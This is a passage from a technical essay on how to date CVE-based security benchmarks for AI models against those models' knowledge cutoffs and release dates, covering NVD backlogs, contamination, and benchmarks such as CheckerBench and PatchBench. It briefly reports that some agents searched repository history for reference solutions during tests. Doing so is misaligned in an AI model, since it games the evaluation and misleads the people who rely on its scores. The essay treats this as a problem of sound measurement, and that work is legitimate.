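Under the 2026 policy, these filters affect the kinds of flaws in recent samples as well as the samples' size and age. If NIST had worked through its queue in order, the filters would only have made recent samples smaller and a little older. For example, a benchmark builder might collect tasks in late 2026 for a model with a cutoff at the end of 2025, and keep only records with a CPE statement from NIST. Nearly every record from 2023 would qualify, including flaws in small libraries and website add-ons. The qualifying records from the summer of 2026 would mostly be flaws in operating systems, browsers, security products and government software, along with some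 that attackers had already exploited.

The two groups would then differ in more than their dates. A flaw in an operating system's kernel may be much harder to exploit than a missing permission check in a WordPress add-on, so a model could score lower on the newer tasks without having memorised any of the older ones. The selection could also raise scores on the newer tasks, if exploited flaws tend to be easier to exploit. Without a separate measure of difficulty, the tester cannot know which effect is larger.

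Filters that depend on NVD enrichment can also make a benchmark hard to reproduce. Someone who runs the same pipeline six months later may get more tasks for the same period, because analysts will have enriched more records. Builders can prevent this by saving a copy of the data and recording the download date. They can reduce the selection effect by drawing tasks from the CVE List and using filters that do not depend on NIST's enrichment.

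### The case of CVE-Bench

To build CVE-Bench, the set of 40 web application flaws introduced earlier, Zhu and colleagues considered all CVEs published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. Throughout that window, NVD enrichment had almost stopped or was only beginning to recover, and about 13,000 records were awaiting enrichment midway through it.

They required a free and open-source web application, a flaw that did not depend on one platform, and a successful reproduction. They also focused on flaws rated "critical", meaning a CVSS score of at least 9.0. Only this criterion could depend on enrichment, and the paper does not specify who assigned the scores. The scores could have come from NIST, from the CNAs or, if the team collected them after early July 2024, from CISA by way of the NVD. Given the backlog, NIST is unlikely to have scored every candidate soon after publication.

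The answer would matter most for flaws near the threshold. Of the 40 tasks, 12 have a score of 9.1 and one has exactly 9.0, so about a third of the benchmark is within a tenth of a point of the cutoff. Another scorer might have rated some of these below 9.0 and some of the excluded flaws at or above it. Nothing in the paper suggests that Zhu and colleagues accepted only scores from NIST, but if they did, they would also have missed every critical flaw that NIST's analysts had not yet scored.

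The publication dates look sound as records of when the CVEs appeared, except possibly for 14 May. Seven tasks have that date, the day the NVD recovered from its trouble with the new record format, and none is dated between 9 and 13 May, so some of the seven may have been in the CVE List a few days earlier. The cluster does not prove this, because seven other tasks share the date 6 June, when NIST reported no such problem. The difference could matter only for a model whose cutoff fell in that week of May.

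The other qualification is that two flaws in WordPress add-ons, CVE-2023-37999 and CVE-2023-51483, have publication dates of 17 May 2024 but identifiers from 2023. Under the numbering rules, someone had either reserved each identifier or disclosed the flaw by the end of 2023. If the flaws had been disclosed by then, these tasks are at least four and a half months older than their dates suggest.

The same method would produce a different benchmark today if it relied on NIST's own analysis. Two of CVE-Bench's applications, Cacti and Zabbix, monitor computer systems and would probably count as critical software. Its payroll system, its online shop for medicines and most of its five AI applications probably would not, unless a federal agency used them.

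### GitHub's review queue

The reviewers of GitHub's database, a possible alternative to the NVD, are also under strain. They check advisories and match them to packages, and benchmark builders who look for flaws in a particular package rely on that work much as others rely on CPE statements. An entry may be unreviewed because it is waiting for a reviewer, because it concerns software that GitHub does not cover, or because it does not describe a real vulnerability.

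GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* reports that GitHub reviewed 3,734 newly reported advisories in 2025, about 310 a month and 19% more than in 2024. Reviews of older advisories fell from 2,093 in 2024 to 367 in 2025 because GitHub was running out of old entries to check. At that point the queue seemed to be under control.

In May 2026 GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories, the most in its history and more than five times its usual monthly output. According to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), this still wasn't enough to keep up with simultaneous increases in private reports, project advisories and requests for CVE identifiers.

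According to Pixee's *The Same Bug Was True and False in the Same Week* (2026), a newsletter from a security company, private reports rose from about 550 to over 3,000 a week between January and May, and projects' own advisories rose from 650 to more than 5,000 a week. GitHub received nearly 4,000 requests for CVE identifiers in May alone, almost ten times as many as a year earlier. Review times grew from days to weeks.

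As with the NVD, a late review does not change when an advisory became public. But a benchmark builder who collected only reviewed entries in early June 2026 could have missed many flaws that were public in May, especially those that reached GitHub through the NVD, since those tend to wait longer for review.

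## The model's side of the split: knowledge cutoff and release date

Testers need to compare the date a vulnerability became public with a date for the model, and they usually use the knowledge cutoff that the developer states. Developers publish this cutoff to tell users how current a model's answers will be. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a paper on testing models' predictions of future events, warns that developers do not intend it to separate training data from test data. The cutoff does not guarantee that the training data contains nothing later.

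### What developers state

OpenAI's documentation page for GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 but no separate end date for the training data. A tester therefore cannot tell whether the data stop on that day or only become sparse.

Anthropic defines a model's "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and its "training data cutoff" as the end of the broader range of data used to train it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information through July 2025 but describes the model's knowledge as most reliable only through January 2025. Judged by the reliable cutoff, a flaw fixed in April 2025 would look new to this model, even though the fix could have been in its training data. A time split therefore needs to use the training data cutoff.

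Even that date can be hard to establish. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists a knowledge cutoff of May 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of the training data. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists August 2025 as the reliable cutoff and January 2026 as the training data cutoff. A cautious tester would use January 2026, eight months later than the date in the hub.

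Anthropic has published less about its newest models. In early October 2026, the hub had no cutoff for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 or Fable 5.1. At the end of October, *Models overview* listed June 2026 for all four. That date appears to be a knowledge cutoff, since the models came out in September and October, but the page referred readers to the hub for the difference between reliable knowledge and training data.

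### Why the stated date can mislead

Training data usually contain little about the last months before the cutoff, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. For a flaw fixed in that period, the data may contain the commit but no advisory or exploit. If a tester counts such flaws as pre-cutoff tasks, they can hide an effect of memory, as embargoed flaws with early reservation dates can. The six months between Sonnet 4.5's two cutoffs give some idea of how long this sparse period can last.

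Later data can also enter in post-training, when a developer turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant. Anthropic gives a cutoff of May 2025 for the public internet data used to train Claude Opus 4.6. It gives no dates for the other training data, which includes non-public data from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to their use, and data Anthropic generated itself. The model came out in February 2026, nine months after the stated cutoff. During that time, a contractor could have written a coding exercise based on a recent security fix, or a user could have pasted such a fix into a conversation. There is no public evidence that either happened with a benchmark task, but the stated cutoff does not rule it out.

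A developer may update a model without changing its name, so a cutoff that was right for one version can be wrong for the next. Some names include a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 for the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The name of the default version of GPT-6 Astra, "gpt-6-astra", has no date. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, the vast majority of developers do not change a version's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) after its release. But they may update the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, which can contain newer information. A tester should record the exact version and the day of the test.

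### Estimating a cutoff from the model's behaviour

Researchers have also tried to measure cutoffs directly. An influential early attempt, *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), defined a model's "effective cutoff" for a source such as Wikipedia as the date of the version that the model matches most closely.

To find each model's effective cutoff, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured the model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each successive word or word fragment. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent, on average, to the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely continuations. They took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the effective cutoff.

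For three families of models trained on the Pile data set, the effective cutoff was March 2020, the date of the data set's copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama, another open model, had an effective cutoff in mid-2019, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Recent crawls of the web contained many old copies, and the programs meant to remove duplicates had missed copies with small differences.

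An effective cutoff is therefore unsafe as a benchmark boundary. A tester who used mid-2019 for RedPajama would have treated more than three years of text as unseen, although the model had trained on some of it. The method can still show which version of a document most closely matches what a model learned. A similar effect could occur with source code, where old copies of a vulnerable file may far outnumber copies of the fixed one.

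The method is still in use. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) took the effective cutoffs of eight models from the earlier work and applied the published code to five more. But the method requires the probabilities that a model assigns to each piece of text, and developers of closed models seldom provide these in full.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, avoided this requirement by asking models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 2 by how well they matched a reference answer. An algorithm then searched for dates after which the average grade dropped abruptly.

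For xAI's Grok-4, the first drop came in November 2024, the same month as the developer's stated cutoff, but the model's answer when asked for its cutoff was November 2023. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, the only drop came in September 2023, ten months before the stated cutoff of July 2024, and the model's answer was September 2021. A model's own answer is evidently less reliable than the developer's documentation.

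Claude Sonnet 4's average grade dropped twice, from 1.25 until February 2023 to 0.93 until December 2024 and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on data up to early 2023 and added a more limited selection later. If so, a single cutoff would hide a long period for which the training data covers only some events.

A drop in the grades does not show that the training data ended there, because a model can forget or never properly learn what it was trained on. The last drop for Google's Gemma 3 was in May 2024 for the 27-billion-parameter version, but in January 2024 for the 4-billion-parameter version. If Google trained both on similar data, the smaller model retained less of the later material.

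Refusals make the grades harder to interpret. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the drop came at the end of October 2023, after which the model declined 99% of the questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* also reports that this version denied knowledge of any event from November 2023 onward, which matches its official cutoff. A developer can train a model to decline such questions, so the refusals could hide later knowledge. The paper concludes from an example that actual knowledge may extend up to a few months past the stated date.

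*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) distinguishes four cutoffs: the one the developer states, the one a model gives when asked, the one implied by which facts it claims to know, and the "actual" one implied by its accuracy. The actual cutoff is the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the midpoint between chance and the model's accuracy for 2015 to 2020. If chance is 50% and accuracy for 2015 to 2020 is 90%, the midpoint is 70%. A quarter with an average of 65% then falls after the "actual" cutoff, even though the model has clearly learned some of the facts.

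These tests can prove a stated cutoff wrong, because a model that reliably answers unpredictable questions about later events must have had later data. However, a model that fails them may still have seen a particular security fix. The questions also cover general facts and news, whereas the developer may have collected source code up to a different date.

### The release date as a boundary

Using the release date avoids most of these difficulties. If the weights do not change after release, nothing first written later can have influenced them through pretraining or post-training. CheckerBench splits by release date.

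Pęzik and colleagues call the release date a hard upper bound for models whose weights anyone can download. It is less reliable for models that run only on the developer's servers, because outsiders cannot check that the weights have stayed the same. It also does not rule out training on the developer's own private reports. If the model can search the web during the test, neither the release date nor the cutoff offers any protection.

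Moving the boundary from the stated cutoff to the release date leaves fewer qualifying tasks. For Opus 4.6, it excludes nine months of vulnerabilities. This loss may be shrinking, since *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* observed in 2025 that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates. Claude Opus 5's cutoff and release date are only two months apart, in May and July 2026.

Sharing a test set among several models rules out more tasks, because a task is new to all of them only if it is newer than the latest boundary in the group. Suppose a tester knows the earliest public date of every flaw and can build ten tasks from each month, up to the end of October 2026. The table applies this to four models, using the cutoffs and release dates that Anthropic gives in its hub and, for Opus 5.5, the June 2026 date from *Models overview*. It leaves out the boundary month because these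 dates do not include a day.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Tasks after cutoff | Tasks after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | February 2026 | 170 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | June 2026 | 90 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 2026 | 50 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 40 | 10 |
| All four together | June 2026 | September 2026 | 40 | 10 |

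If the split uses release dates, the first three models could share 30 tasks, but adding Opus 5.5 leaves only 10. The shared set shrinks further each time someone tests a newer model on it. The tester could instead give each model its own set of new tasks, but a difference between two models' scores might then reflect differences in task difficulty.

### How few tasks remained in KEX-bench

The shortage is even greater when tasks are hard to build. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced KEX-bench, a set of 45 tasks from 40 CVEs in the Linux and Windows kernels. The agent has to turn a flaw into an "exploit primitive", a limited but controlled effect that an attacker could build on, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen location in kernel memory. Jang and colleagues switched off web search and tested each task with and without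 a reference proof of concept.

They compared the publication dates of all 40 CVEs with the developers' documented cutoffs. If a developer gave an exact day, CVEs published on that day counted as pre-cutoff. If a developer gave only a month, CVEs published in that month were excluded from both groups.

| Model | Documented cutoff | CVEs published after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.3-Codex | 31 August 2025 | 1 |
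| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May 2025 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | January 2025 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Not documented | Not classified |

Jang and colleagues could not classify any tasks for Kimi K2.5 because they found no knowledge cutoff from its developer. An estimate like those in LLMLagBench could have suggested a date, but it would have marked only the date after which the model's answers became worse. The release date would have been a safer boundary.

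Only three different CVEs fell after any model's cutoff. Because Jang and colleagues ran some models in more than one agent program, these three produced 16 post-cutoff results in each setting, 13 of them on Windows tasks. They did not report a combined success rate for tasks before and after the cutoff because it would have counted the same few CVEs repeatedly and mixed the effect of their age with differences in platform and difficulty.

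Only one CVE was new to every classified model, and the counts imply that it is a Windows flaw. Without a reference proof of concept, the agents succeeded in only 3 of 220 attempts at Windows tasks, so a failure on that task would reveal almost nothing about the role of memory.

The counts also depend on which of Anthropic's dates one uses. Two of the three CVEs were new to Haiku 4.5 but not to Opus 4.6, so their records must have come out between March and May 2025. In *Models overview*, Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 a training data cutoff of July 2025, which would reduce its count from three to one. Sonnet 4.6's training data cutoff of January 2026 would probably reduce its count to zero, since none of the 40 CVEs has an identifier later than 2025. Using release dates would probably leave no tasks for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, both released in February 2026.

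## Which date should define "post-cutoff"

After choosing a boundary for the model, a tester must decide which of a vulnerability's dates to compare with it. The safest choice is the earliest day on which anything that would help with the task is known to have been public. Finding that date takes work, so many benchmark builders use a date they can download instead.

### The argument step by step

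A tester who treats a post-cutoff task as a fair test of skill reasons roughly as follows:

1. Nothing that gives away the task was public before date D.
2. The model's training data ends before D.
3. So the model has not seen anything that gives away the task.
4. So if the model solves the task, it does so through skill.

Testers can rarely be sure when a flaw first became public or when a model's training data ends. There may be an earlier public trace than the one they found, and the training data may run past the developer's stated cutoff. Either error can make a task look post-cutoff when it isn't. For example, if the earliest known trace of a flaw is an advisory from 10 May and the model's stated cutoff is 30 April, the task appears to fall ten days after the cutoff. But the model could still have seen the flaw if someone described it on a mailing list on 25 April, or if the training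 data ran to 15 May.

Dates are therefore more reliable for excluding a task from the post-cutoff set than for including it. One page published before the cutoff proves that the flaw was already public, but if a search finds only later pages, an earlier one may still exist. A more thorough search makes that less likely but can't rule it out.

The third step also assumes that developers train only on public material, which, as the previous section explained, is not always true.

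### What gives a task away

A public fix gives away most of a patching task, as noted earlier, but this isn't true of every task. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a known flaw and its fix, and asks it to write a checker, a rule that a code-analysis tool can use to find such flaws without running the program. The checker must report the flaw in the old version of the code but not in the fixed version. Remembering the fix is of little use because the model already has it, but remembering a published checker for the same flaw would help much more. The same vulnerability can therefore need different dates in a patching benchmark and in *CheckerBench*.

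Training on the vulnerable code alone doesn't reveal a new flaw. For older flaws, a model may have learned to connect the code with a published vulnerability. He et al. tested this by showing two models the pre-fix code for 100 CVEs and asking them to give the CVE number only if they recognised the specific case. Claude Opus 4.8 named the right CVE for 10 of them, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 8. When the team replaced the names of internal functions and variables with other meaningful names, each model got only one right.

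The original names evidently helped the models recognise the flaws, but recognition seems to have helped much less with writing checkers. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 42 of the 100 tasks with the original names and 39 with the new ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 54 and 52. Each model had one attempt per task, so differences of two or three tasks could easily be chance. A model might also remember a fix without remembering its CVE number, which this test would not detect.

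A model can also know a project well without knowing about the flaw. It may remember where the project handles passwords, or which function reads a file header. This familiarity is acceptable in a test of how well a model finds new flaws in popular open-source software, since the model will have it in real use too. But as an estimate of how the model would do on a company's private code, the score is probably too high, and using CVEs with later dates doesn't correct it.

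Earlier bugs of the same kind are a harder problem. A model may have trained on the fix for an almost identical mistake elsewhere in the project, or on an incomplete fix for the same one. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a partial fix can leave such a bug behind. In mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby, a function call with 15 or more arguments should pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in the compiler, some calls with 15 arguments did not, and mruby then read memory it should not have when it ran the program. The developers corrected the number. An AI agent given the same flaw instead added a check where the program crashed. This stopped the reported crash, but similar calls could still cause the same error through other routines.

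If a maintainer had merged the agent's patch, the remaining error could later have received its own CVE. The dates on that CVE would have been correct, but they would not have shown its link to the first report. A tester can catch such cases only by comparing each task with earlier fixes in the same project. As a similar precaution, He and colleagues keep tasks from the same repository or with similar patches together when they split their data set.

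### When an unseen task still does not measure skill

A model can also get a good score on an unseen task because the scoring is too lenient. SEC-bench, a set of 300 patching tasks for C and C++ programs, accepts a patch if the supplied proof of concept no longer crashes the program. Shen and colleagues found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 97.3% of them when running GPT-5.6 Sol. A patch like the one for mruby passes this test even though it doesn't fix the underlying mistake.

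Their own benchmark, PatchBench, has 213 tasks and a stricter test. It tries each patch on other inputs that trigger the same flaw, checks that the program still handles ordinary inputs correctly, and runs the project's own tests. Across 11 agents, an average of 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% passed every check. Even if every task were dated correctly, checking only for the original crash would still have almost doubled the agents' measured success rate.

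The agent may also find the answer during the test. giovannigatti did not give the models a shell, partly because agents elsewhere had used one to search a project's history for the reference solution. Shen and colleagues switched off web search for the same reason.

### The dating rules compared

The table lists six rules for deciding whether a task is post-cutoff. "Too new" means the rule can accept a task even though useful material was public before the cutoff. "Too old" means the rule can reject a task that was still secret at the cutoff.

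| Rule | What the builder needs | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| CVE reservation date | A field in the CVE record | In both directions: too old for embargoed flaws, too new for flaws that received an identifier late |
| CVE publication date | A field in the CVE record | Too new whenever a fix, report or exploit was public first |
| Date of the fix commit | The right commit and, ideally, the day it became public | Too old if developers wrote the fix in private; too new if an advisory, bug report or earlier version of the patch was public first |
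| Publication and fix both after the cutoff | Both of those dates | Too new if something else was public earlier; too old for some fixes written in private |
| Publication date plus a safety margin | The publication date and a waiting period | Too new if the lag exceeds the margin; rejects many tasks that really are new |
| Earliest documented public date, with unresolved tasks left unclassified | A search of records, repositories, mailing lists and exploit sites | Too new if the search missed something; loses tasks whose dates nobody can settle |

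The reservation date is the weakest of these because it does not show whether anything was public. The publication date is better because its errors go in a known direction. It can be the right choice when a tester wants to reproduce what security teams knew at the time, as in the disclosure-clock method for training detectors on labelled flaws.

Requiring both the fix and the CVE record to come after the cutoff dates the task by whichever came first. This covers the common case, where the fix precedes the record, and the rarer one, where a flaw becomes public before anyone has fixed it. But the builder has to find the fix commit for every task, and the NVD often does not supply it.

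A safety margin requires no such search. The builder excludes CVEs published in the first few months after the cutoff, in the hope that most fixes for later CVEs also came after the cutoff. This makes the benchmark smaller, and a few CVEs with very old fixes will still get through.

### A set that passed both date checks

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization*, checked the dates of both the disclosure and the fix. Their system reads a CVE description and picks out the commit that fixed the flaw from a list of candidates. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, whose training cutoff they give as October 2023. From their 750 test vulnerabilities, they selected 25 with identifiers beginning CVE-2024. All 25 were officially disclosed after 1 January 2024, and their fix commits were dated after the cutoff. The system found the right fix for 22 of them.

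Xu and colleagues conclude that information about these vulnerabilities is "completely absent" from the model's training data. The two dates make this likely but don't prove it. An earlier version of a patch may already have been public, as in the earlier Python library case, or someone may have reported the bug publicly before anyone wrote the fix.

Seeing the fix early would probably not have made much difference on this task, because the system has the fix among its candidates and only has to match it to the CVE description. A model trained before the CVE was announced might have seen the commit, but it would normally not have seen the commit linked to the CVE. The disclosure date therefore matters more here, though the fix date would matter more in a patching benchmark, where the commit is the answer.

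### CheckerBench's date ledger

He and colleagues kept a more detailed record of dates. For all 300 CheckerBench tasks, they archived the CVE record as it stood on 15 September 2026. Their ledger separately lists the CVE's publication date, any disclosure date given by the CNA, other dated public events, and evidence, which they checked themselves, of when a patch or checker was published. They do not treat discovery dates, reservation dates or the year in the identifier as evidence that anything was public, and they do not accept the dates inside a Git commit without other evidence.

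The tasks cover 297 CVEs, published between 14 June 2010 and 26 June 2026. For 48 tasks, or 16%, the CVE record includes a dated public event from before the record was published. The real share is probably higher, because the count includes only cases where someone entered the earlier event in the record. It likely misses many Linux kernel fixes, which usually become public before their CVEs. The kernel accounts for 107 of the tasks.

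The ledger also resolves one duplicate. The original task list included CVE-2024-7773, which the CVE Program had rejected in favour of CVE-2024-45436. He et al. kept the old number for reference and took the date from the surviving record.

They have not yet traced the first public appearance of every patch and checker, so they do not certify any task as unseen based on its publication date. In comparisons over time, they leave tasks with unresolved dates unclassified. This leaves fewer tasks to compare, but otherwise they would be counting those tasks as "new" simply because nobody had found an earlier source.

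They did count the CVEs published before and after each tested model's release. All release dates below are in 2026.

| Model | Release date | CVEs published before | On the day | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 295 | 2 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 299 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 16 July | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 August | 300 | 0 | 0 |
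| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 August | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| HY4-Preview | 28 August | 300 | 0 | 0 |

(The counts are of tasks, so a CVE with two tasks counts twice.)

Five of the seven models came out after the newest CVE in the benchmark, so they have no post-release tasks. He and colleagues planned to compare scores only over periods with at least 20 different CVEs, and neither Opus 4.8 nor GLM-5.2 has close to that many. A split by stated training cutoff would leave more tasks but give weaker evidence that they were new.

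### One flaw under every rule

He and colleagues illustrate the problem with CVE-2026-10722, one of the three tasks that seem newer than Opus 4.8. It affects cilium/ebpf, a library for loading small programs into the Linux kernel. A malformed file could make the library compute a number too large to store correctly. The maintainers merged a fix on 27 May 2026, in a pull request whose title described it as a repair for crashes on malformed input.

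The official CVE record, MITRE's *cilium ebpf LoadCollectionSpec/LoadCollectionSpecFromReader btf.go loadRawSpec integer overflow* (2026), came a week later. VulDB, the CNA, reserved the identifier at 05:17 UTC on 3 June and published the record at 10:45. The publication time in OSV's *CVE-2026-10722* (2026) is the same to the millisecond, so OSV almost certainly copied it.

A description of the bug may have been public even before the fix was merged. Tenable's *CVE-2026-10722* links to the fix, pull request 2021, and to issue 2019 in the same project. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in one sequence, so the issue was opened first. It may well be the original report of the crash.

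Suppose a tester wants to use this flaw with a model whose training data ends on 31 May 2026. The rules give different answers:

| Rule | Date compared with the cutoff | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CVE reservation date | 3 June | Post-cutoff |
| CVE publication date | 3 June | Post-cutoff |
| Date of the fix | 27 May | Pre-cutoff |
| Publication and fix both after the cutoff | 3 June and 27 May | Rejected, because the fix is too early |
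| Publication date plus a 90-day margin | 3 June, against a boundary of 29 August | Rejected, because the CVE is too recent |
| Earliest documented public date | 27 May or earlier | Pre-cutoff |

The two dates that are easiest to download both give the wrong answer. The margin gives a useful answer only by luck, because it would have rejected the task even if the fix, the issue and the record had all appeared on 3 June.

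A one-week lag between the fix and the CVE record can cause a mistake only when the model's cutoff falls within that week, so the choice of rule would matter less for a model with a different cutoff. If the training data ended on 30 April, the fix and the record would both fall after it, and only the margin would reject the task, unless the issue turned out to date from April. If the data ended on 30 June, both would fall before it.

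Opus 4.8's release on 28 May did fall within it. By its earliest known date, this task predates the model's release, so Opus 4.8 has at most two post-release tasks. Anthropic is very unlikely to have trained the model on a fix that appeared the day before its release, but a tester who uses the release date as a strict boundary should apply it to the fix as well.

### How many tasks end up on the wrong side

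A builder who has only publication dates can still estimate the share of tasks that the lag puts on the wrong side of the cutoff. If each fix was public L days before its CVE and the CVEs were published evenly over the W days after the cutoff, that share is L divided by W, up to 100%. In the earlier example, a 54-day lag and a 180-day window put 30% of the CVEs on the wrong side.

When the lags differ, the builder averages over the tasks:

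**Misdated share = mean of min(L, W) ÷ W**

Here min(L, W) is the smaller of the two numbers. It stops a very long lag from counting for more than one misdated task.

This invented example uses a 180-day window and four groups of tasks. The last column shows the result if the builder waits 90 days after the cutoff and then collects CVEs for 180 days.

| Lag between fix and CVE | Share of all tasks | Misdated if the window starts at the cutoff | Misdated if it starts 90 days later |
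|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 days | 40% | 17% | 0% |
| 120 days | 20% | 67% | 17% |
| 400 days | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| **All tasks** | **100%** | **30%** | **13%** |

With no margin, the capped lags average 54 days, or 30% of 180 days. The ordinary average lag is 76 days, which would have given a misleading 42%.

The 90-day wait more than halves the share of misdated tasks by removing all those with a 30-day lag and most of those with a 120-day lag. After 120 days, only tasks with a 400-day lag are still misdated, and the share stays at 10% until the wait exceeds 220 days. To remove all of these tasks, the builder would have to wait 400 days or look up when the fixes became public.

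The share of misdated tasks also depends on how long the builder collects CVEs after the cutoff. It would be half for a 60-day window and 20% for a 360-day window. Builders who hurry to test a new model on the latest vulnerabilities are therefore the most exposed to this error.

A misdated task does not always raise the score, since the model may not have trained on the fix or may not remember it. Suppose a model solves 40% of new tasks and 60% of misdated ones. Its overall score would be 46% if 30% of tasks were misdated, and about 43% if 13% were. The error in the score is the misdated share multiplied by the difference between the two solve rates, so it can be small even when many dates are wrong.

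The estimate also depends on knowing the lags, and the available measurements vary widely between projects. It assumes that CVEs appear at a steady rate, so a batch of disclosures just after the cutoff would make the result worse.

Splitting by release date provides a safety margin if the model is released well after its training data ends. In this example, the nine-month gap for Claude Opus 4.6 would cover all but the 400-day group, but the two-month gap for Claude Opus 5 gives much less protection.

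### Would an early fix have helped the model?

This matters only if training on an early fix can help a model later. giovannigatti warned that the fixes in his 20 patching tasks might be much older than their CVEs, but he thinks a serious leak is unlikely. He argues that a model may have trained on some of the fixes, but probably not on the advisory, the vulnerable code and the fix together in a form that would lead it straight to the answer. He knows of no principled way to check this without the training data.

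The training data may indeed contain nothing that connects a vague commit with a later advisory, but the model doesn't need to have seen the vulnerable code, the fix and the advisory together. The benchmark supplies the vulnerable code and, in one of its three settings, the advisory as well, so the model only needs to have memorized the corrected code. The fix commit also shows the old and new versions of the changed lines side by side, so the vulnerable code and its fix usually do appear together.

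giovannigatti's results give some support to his view. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved half of its 60 runs, and no model solved four of the 20 tasks in any setting. In one run, GPT-5.5 opened the right file on its third turn. The fix was a two-line check that a user had verified their email address, but the model spent its remaining turns searching elsewhere and never edited the file. It clearly did not recall the answer on that occasion. Other tasks could still have benefited from memory, and the benchmark is too small to show a modest effect.

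Shen and colleagues looked for recalled fixes more directly. They compared the patches that models wrote for SEC-bench with the ones the developers had written. An ordinary text comparison would have been misleading, because two patches can make the same repair with different comments and error messages. They therefore created a score called DiffBLEU, which combines four measures:

- the overlap between the changed pieces of code (30%)
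- the same overlap with more weight on the programming language's keywords (30%)
- the similarity in the structure of the surrounding code (20%)
- the similarity in how data move through that code (20%).

They counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75 out of 1. In a sample they checked by hand, this threshold produced no false positives. The table shows the share of patches above the threshold when a model worked from an extract of the relevant code, and when it worked as an agent with the whole repository, the crash report and the proof of concept.

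| Model and agent program | Model with a code extract | Agent with the whole repository |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, with OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

One match was a fix for OpenEXR, an image library. Codex added the same check as the developers did, in the same place and with the same return value, but it worded the error message differently and also changed a loop.

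These matches are consistent with memory but don't prove it. A missing length check often has one natural repair, and two programmers who understand the bug may write nearly the same lines. Shen and colleagues suggest that agents match the developers more often because the extra context helps them recall the fix, but it could equally have helped them work out the right fix. A person checking patches by hand can see that two match, but not why. A useful comparison would be the match rate for flaws fixed after the models were released. If it were also about 25%, memory would explain little of the result.

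The evidence from PatchBench has the same difficulty. Shen and colleagues built it by moving old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same projects, then renaming variables and rearranging the code so that the original fix would no longer work. The share of patches they classed as memorised fell to almost zero. But changing the code also makes an agent that works out the repair for itself less likely to match the original fix closely. PatchBench also includes only flaws whose fix lies outside the functions in the crash report, and agents tend to put their patches inside those functions. The share would therefore probably have fallen to some extent even if the agents had memorised nothing.

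Another of their results suggests that memory mattered little for stopping the crashes. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 97.3% of SEC-bench tasks and 97.2% of PatchBench tasks, even though close matches had almost disappeared. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different flaws. Still, an agent that could pass SEC-bench's lenient test only by recalling fixes should have done much worse on PatchBench.

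A model is also more likely to remember the fixes in SEC-bench than the ones giovannigatti had in mind. The benchmark's vulnerabilities are public and mostly old, so a model may have seen a fix many times, in later versions of the program and in copies elsewhere. A fix merged a few weeks before the cutoff would appear far less often in the training data. The 25% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often models recall such recent fixes, and is probably too high.

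giovannigatti's view remains plausible for fixes that appeared shortly before the cutoff, but the evidence does not justify treating those tasks as unseen. In a patching benchmark, the builder should date each task by when any version of the fix first became public. For tasks where a model must find or reproduce a flaw, the builder should also consider when bug reports and proofs of concept became public. If the builder can't settle the date, the task can stay in the benchmark for other purposes, but it should not count as post-cutoff.

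Publishing the separate dates, as He and colleagues do, is more useful than publishing only a label. Testers who have a model with a different cutoff, or who find an issue report that others missed, can then sort the tasks again without repeating the whole search.

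## What comparisons of scores before and after the cutoff can show

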